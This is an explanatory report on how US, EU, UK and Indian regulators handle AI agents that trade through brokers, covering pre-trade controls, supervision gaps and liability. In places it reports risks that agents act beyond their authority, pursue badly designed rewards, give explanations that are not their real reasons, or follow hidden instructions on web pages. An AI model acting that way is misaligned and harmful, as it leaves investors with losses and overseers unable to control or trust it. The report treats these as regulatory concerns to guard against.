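At least once a year, the broker must follow written procedures to review whether its controls work, and it must keep a record of the review. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. FINRA has criticised brokers whose records didn't list which systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed. A more detailed record would not have helped Knight Capital much, because its 2011 review did not cover the possibility of a router malfunctioning.

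### FINRA and SEC examinations

FINRA examines brokers by requesting records, interviewing staff and checking whether controls work as the broker's documents describe. Each year it publishes a report on the findings of its examinations and other programmes, which brokers use to plan their compliance work. The 2026 edition, which appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, added a section on generative AI.

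The section on AI agents warns that an agent may act without approval or beyond its authority. It also warns that an agent may disclose sensitive data, lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, or pursue a badly designed reward in a way that harms investors. Ruppert repeats these other three concerns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, and lists six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore. They include trade execution agents, which analyse the market, develop strategies and carry out trades. The post creates no new requirements, and Ruppert notes that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral, meaning they apply whatever tools a firm uses.

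FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, took the same position in October 2026, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He said that firms' supervisory obligations don't change because of AI and that having accountable people at each firm will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

Ruppert and Randich were both discussing AI that brokers use in their own business. Robinhood's staff can answer for the model in an agent that Robinhood builds, but when a customer connects an agent, nobody at the broker chose the model, wrote its instructions or tested it.

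The SEC also examines brokers, along with investment advisers, funds and other registrants, more than 34,000 in total. On 23 October 2026 it published its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began that month. The priorities use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, following an executive order, but the legal standards are the same. According to Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will check whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether their controls match those descriptions, and whether their algorithms give advice that suits the investor. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) describes concerns about firms' use of AI in their core operations and criminals' use of it in cyberattacks. Neither concern covers a customer's own agent, but if a broker advertised a maximum trade size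 for agents, examiners could check that the limit worked.

Legal 500's *SEC Releases FY2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that the SEC also plans joint examinations with the CFTC and shares information with FINRA. This would help with an agent that trades both shares and futures.

### EU law

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading broadly. The definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to send it, when, at what price and for how many shares. An agent that decides to buy 40 shares at no more than $100.20 meets that part of the definition even if a person approves the order. An agent that only suggests which share to buy does not, as long as the customer decides the details and enters the order.

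RTS 6, which fills in the details, requires five pre-trade controls:

1. Price collars.
2. Maximum order values.
3. Maximum order volumes, meaning quantities.
4. Limits on the number of messages.
5. Throttles that stop a strategy after repeated automatic executions.

A firm must in principle apply all five controls to every instrument it trades by algorithm, and it can't rely only on the exchange's checks. If one control is irrelevant or another already does its job, the firm has to explain the omission in its annual self-assessment. The example account would fall short because it has a price collar and a maximum value, but no quantity limit, message limit or throttle. An agent stuck in a loop could place and cancel the same small order thousands of times without breaking any of the account's five rules.

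The self-assessment leads to a validation report covering the firm's algorithms, governance and plans for operating after a failure. The risk management function is mainly responsible for the report, internal auditors review it if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each one.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing is guidance for national supervisors and firms, with a weaker legal status than MiFID II and RTS 6. Firms that depart from it don't have to explain why, but where it restates RTS 6, for instance on the five controls, the underlying duty is binding. The briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, which ESMA and the national supervisors carried out because of the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares. Most firms had such controls, but the quality of the controls varied.

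MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI specifically, so ESMA applies their general provisions to it. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. This standard is hard to meet with a language model, because the explanation it generates for a decision may not be the real reason for it. The gate around the model would be much easier to explain. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. With a hosted model, the AI company could make those changes without the firm noticing.

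#### Outside software and direct access

An investment firm that trades with someone else's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. Its contract with the supplier should let it monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, the supplier can promise in the contract to meet it, but the firm still answers to the regulator. ESMA also expects the firm to help set the limits instead of accepting the supplier's defaults.

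If a fund manager in Paris built a trading agent on an American company's model, the manager would be responsible for the agent's orders. The AI company isn't an EU investment firm, and supplying the model wouldn't transfer the manager's duties to it.

With direct electronic access, a client sends orders to a trading venue using a broker's trading code. The broker must ensure that the client complies with the rules, and if the client isn't a regulated investment firm, the broker alone is responsible. The broker must vet clients beforehand and run its own controls even if the client also has controls.

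Private customers rarely have this kind of access, because the EU generally doesn't count ordinary online brokerage as direct electronic access. But ESMA's briefing also says that a firm engages in algorithmic trading if it executes an order started by an algorithm that "another market participant" runs. A broker might therefore need all the RTS 6 controls for orders from customers' agents. ESMA's example involves one firm that generates orders and another that executes them, so it isn't clear whether a private customer counts. Even if RTS 6 doesn't apply, ESMA expects brokers to have suitable checks against erroneous orders and to review those checks periodically.

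#### The AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which must pass an assessment before they go on sale. According to ESMA's briefing, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year. A trading system meant to interact directly with people may still have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling them they are talking to an AI. This probably applies to an agent that chats with its owner, but the disclosure doesn't make the agent's orders safer.

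### The United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU, and the FCA's handbook has related rules for trading firms, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In its 2025 review of firms that trade with their own money, the FCA found that most understood their obligations under RTS 6. However, compliance varied considerably, even allowing for differences in size and complexity, according to the law firm CMS.

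The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

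Under the UK's Consumer Duty, firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. This could require more of a broker than the American market access rule does. If a broker knew that customers' agents often sent an order again when the reply to the first was lost, a duplicate check would be an obvious way to prevent that harm, even when the extra purchases posed no risk to the broker.

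The FCA is more specific than FINRA about agents that customers bring. It expects firms to work out how they will tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also warns AI companies that they may need authorisation for activities such as financial advice, even if they call themselves technology providers. The FCA acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as advice when a language model uses personal context.

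These expectations are still fairly general. The FCA's October guidance on AI created no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI labs to develop a framework for agentic finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

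### India's rules for retail algorithms

In February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules specifically for private customers who trade by algorithm. When a customer uses an outside company's algorithm through a broker's interface, SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the company as its agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The broker handles the customer's complaints. It must also tie access to a key specific to that customer and to a fixed internet address, so that the orders can be traced.

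Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them with the exchange, through the broker, only if they send more than ten orders per second, a threshold set by the exchanges. Stricter rules apply to a company that sells a "black box", an algorithm whose logic the user can't see or reproduce. It must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if the logic changes.

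The speed threshold of ten orders a second would miss most language-model agents. A customer's home-made agent that places ten orders a day would go unregistered, and its orders would carry only a general tag. The black-box rule fits a commercial agent better, but it is hard to decide when the agent's logic has changed. A new version of the model might count as a change. The agent may also switch approaches after reading the morning's news, and registering every switch would be impractical.

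India's rules settle who is responsible when a customer uses a commercial algorithm through a broker, a question American rules leave in dispute. But India's rules also give brokers a reason to admit only companies they trust, so customers have fewer to choose from.

### How supervisors find out

Supervisors have several ways to learn about a trading problem, and each leaves something out when a customer's agent is involved:

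| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examination | The broker's controls, records and staff at the time | Software on the customer's own computer |
| EU validation report | The firm's account of its own algorithms | Algorithms that customers run |
| Algorithm identifier | Which algorithm, or which type, sent an order | The customer's individual agent, if many share a tag |
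| Order records | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades | The agent's instructions and what it read |
| Enforcement case | Documents and testimony about one failure | Failures that nobody reported or investigated |

EU transaction reports have a field for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. This field doesn't identify a customer's agent, because the agent's decision comes from outside the firm.

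The SEC is considering scrapping the Consolidated Audit Trail, the main US record of orders, in its current form and overseeing trading data directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. Whoever runs the database, it would help regulators oversee agents only if brokers had to mark agents' orders.

Records are only useful if someone reviews them. On 5 November 2026 FINRA fined a brokerage firm $4.2 million, partly because it hadn't promptly investigated an account that generated nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation over about 18 months, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). That is about 34 alerts per trading day. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. More broadly, the firm had grown faster than its compliance programme, which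 could easily happen at a broker that adds 150,000 agent accounts in a few months.

Enforcement is also slow. Citigroup sold its mistaken basket in minutes, and regulators fined it two years later. A case can lead other firms to fix their controls, but it comes too late to prevent the original losses.

#### When the agent runs outside the broker

Some customers run their agents entirely on their own computers. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor, Colin Edsman, who has three Claude agents on a laptop. One scans the market for shares to buy, another checks open positions before the close, and the third writes a weekly report. The broker gets only the requests that reach its tool server, so it has no record of what Edsman told the agents, what they read or which ideas they rejected.

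An examiner inspecting the broker has the same gap. FINRA can demand documents from brokers and their staff, but not from a customer or an AI company that isn't a member. The SEC can subpoena all of them once it opens a formal investigation. By then the customer may have deleted the conversations, and neither the customer nor the AI company has a broker's duty to keep trading records.

When many agents sell the same share at once, this gap makes the cause hard to find. The agents may have acted on the same false rumour, copied each other or followed hidden instructions on a web page. A rumour would call for a correction, while hidden instructions would call for a fraud investigation.

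The broker might not know that an agent placed the order. If the customer lets an agent use the website with their ordinary password, the order can look as though a person typed it. Connections made for agents make such orders easier to identify, because the agent has its own key.

Neil McDonald, US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo, estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Moomoo sells the agent trading feature, so his estimate may be optimistic.

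### An agent that the customer connects

Robinhood disclaims supervision of outside agents, and other brokerage platforms make similar disclosures, according to a letter to the SEC from two members of Congress (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The platforms don't guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and they warn that the agent may misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information or behave unexpectedly. Under these terms, the customer in practice bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong share.

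Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules under it, so a broker can't use its terms to escape those duties. But Robinhood's statement would be a waiver only if the law required the company to supervise the agent, which is disputed.

The broker's duties concerning the order and the account clearly remain. It must seek a reasonably good price, keep records, protect customer data and look for manipulation. If it has market access, it must also apply the pre-trade controls.

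A broker's duty to act in the customer's best interest is less certain. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest imposes that duty when a broker recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer. If an outside agent picks the shares, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. This argument is much weaker when the broker builds the agent and offers it in its own app, as Robinhood has done since September.

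Applied to the example account, the likely results are:

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- |
| An outside agent misreads the toolmaker's results and buys 40 shares, which then fall | The customer |
| The agent orders 400 shares by mistake, and the broker's gate fails to apply the $10,000 limit that the customer had turned on | The broker, at least in part |
| The broker fills a sensible order at a needlessly bad price | The broker |
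| The broker's own agent recommends shares that don't suit the customer | The broker, if the recommendation broke its duty to the customer |
| An update to the outside model makes the agent ignore an instruction | The customer, unless they have a claim against the AI company |

The law has hardly been tested on these questions, so the table is only an informed guess. In the second case, the customer bought $40,080 of shares instead of $4,008. If the shares fell 5% before the customer noticed, the loss would be $2,004, about $1,800 more than on the intended purchase. A dispute over that amount would depend largely on whether the customer could prove that the limit was on, so customers have good reason to save a copy of their settings.

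The customer's claim in the last case would depend on the AI company's terms of service, which typically limit liability. The FCA found that only 40% of consumers recognise they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools, according to The Paypers' report on its October guidance. Many people who connect an agent to a regulated broker may therefore assume they have more protection than they do.

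### The House members' letter to the SEC

Foster and Sherman sent their letter on 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood first let customers connect agents. The letter has seven signatures, though some reports count eight. According to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, all the signatories are Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. They asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to answer 13 questions by 31 July.

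The letter asks whether using a third-party agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers have, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or investment adviser. It asks whether the SEC has required or recommended funding limits, position limits, order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. It also asks whether the SEC formally approved or exempted any platform before launch, and whether the agency needs new powers from Congress.

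Foster and Sherman also want the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The proposal, which the SEC withdrew in June 2025, dealt with conflicts of interest, such as software that steers customers towards trades that earn the firm more money.

*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, reports that the SEC had published no reply to the letter by 13 August. None appears to have followed by early December, though the agency may have answered privately. Its October examination priorities address some of the letter's concerns about accurate disclosure and suitable advice, but they don't settle who is responsible for an agent that a customer connects.

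According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Atkins has listed four areas for potential rulemaking, including how the definitions of broker and dealer apply to software-based trading interfaces. A rule could determine whether a company whose software turns a written instruction into an order is acting as a broker and needs to register.

### Whether agents need new rules

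FINRA and SEC Chairman Atkins both defend technology-neutral rules. Atkins said in a March 2026 speech that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. He accepts that AI could spread errors or abuse much faster, but doesn't think it needs an entirely new regime, according to FindKnowDo. The SEC would look at how firms govern and explain their models without telling them which models to use.

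Regulating the order works well for protecting markets, because an oversized order does the same damage whatever sent it. The rule doesn't need to mention language models. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might already be obsolete, but MiFID II's 2014 definition of algorithmic trading can cover today's agents without an amendment.

Britain's regulators have reached a similar conclusion. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published *The Future of Agentic AI*, consists of the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. All four agree that existing frameworks cover most AI agents, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. In November they added that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for complying with existing law, as Poultney (2026) reported for Law360.

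Organisations that responded to the forum's earlier work also opposed legislation specifically for agents, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*. Their opposition is unsurprising, since many of them would presumably have to comply with such a law. But they also wanted more clarity about how current rules apply, which suggests that existing law is harder to use than its defenders imply.

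In April 2026 the forum itself described the problem that supporters of new rules want to fix. It said that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). This is compatible with its view that existing law covers most agents, because the customer, the broker and the AI company can still dispute who must pay even when a law applies to the agent.

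The case for **registration** is that some agents do the work of an investment adviser. American law defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but excludes publishers whose advice isn't personal. An agent that picks trades based on a customer's holdings seems to fall outside that exclusion. However, its developer may have sold a general-purpose model for $20 a month without knowing that the customer would use it to trade, and requiring every such company to register would be excessive. A more reasonable rule would cover companies that market an agent for investing or build tools specifically for that purpose.

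The argument for testing agents is that customers can't judge their reliability themselves. EU firms already have to test their algorithms before using them and after material changes. But a customer can change an agent's strategy by typing a sentence, so an earlier test may no longer apply. Testing the broker's order checks is more practical. A regulator could require brokers to send oversized, duplicate and badly priced orders through their agent connections and report how many the checks failed to block.

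New rules on **liability** could make whoever is best placed to prevent a loss pay for it. The AI company can fix a model that misreads quantities, and the broker can reject the resulting order. The customer can usually do neither, but chooses the instructions and how much money to risk. If brokers had to cover every bad trade, customers could keep the profits from reckless instructions and pass on the losses. A narrower rule could make the broker liable when a limit it offered fails, and the AI company liable when its agent can be shown to have departed from a clear instruction. Showing this would require a log of the instruction and the agent's actions.

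In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) praises the SEC's handling of electronic trading systems in the 1990s as an example of flexible regulation. After several years of case-by-case letters, the SEC adopted a framework that let these systems register as brokers instead of meeting all the requirements for an exchange. This example gives some support to both sides, because the framework was lighter regulation but also a new set of rules for a new technology. The SEC could similarly create a limited category for companies that offer trading agents.

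The guardrails the letter asks about would be easier to introduce than any of these. The SEC could require brokers that accept outside agents to offer customers a maximum order size and a daily limit, label agents' orders and log every request. These duties would fall on firms that FINRA already examines, and nobody would have to define a good agent. For the example account, they would guarantee that the broker could enforce the $10,000 ceiling and the $30,000 daily limit. The main risk is that some brokers would ban agents in response. Customers who then gave an agent their ordinary password would have no separate account, special limits or labels on the agent's orders.
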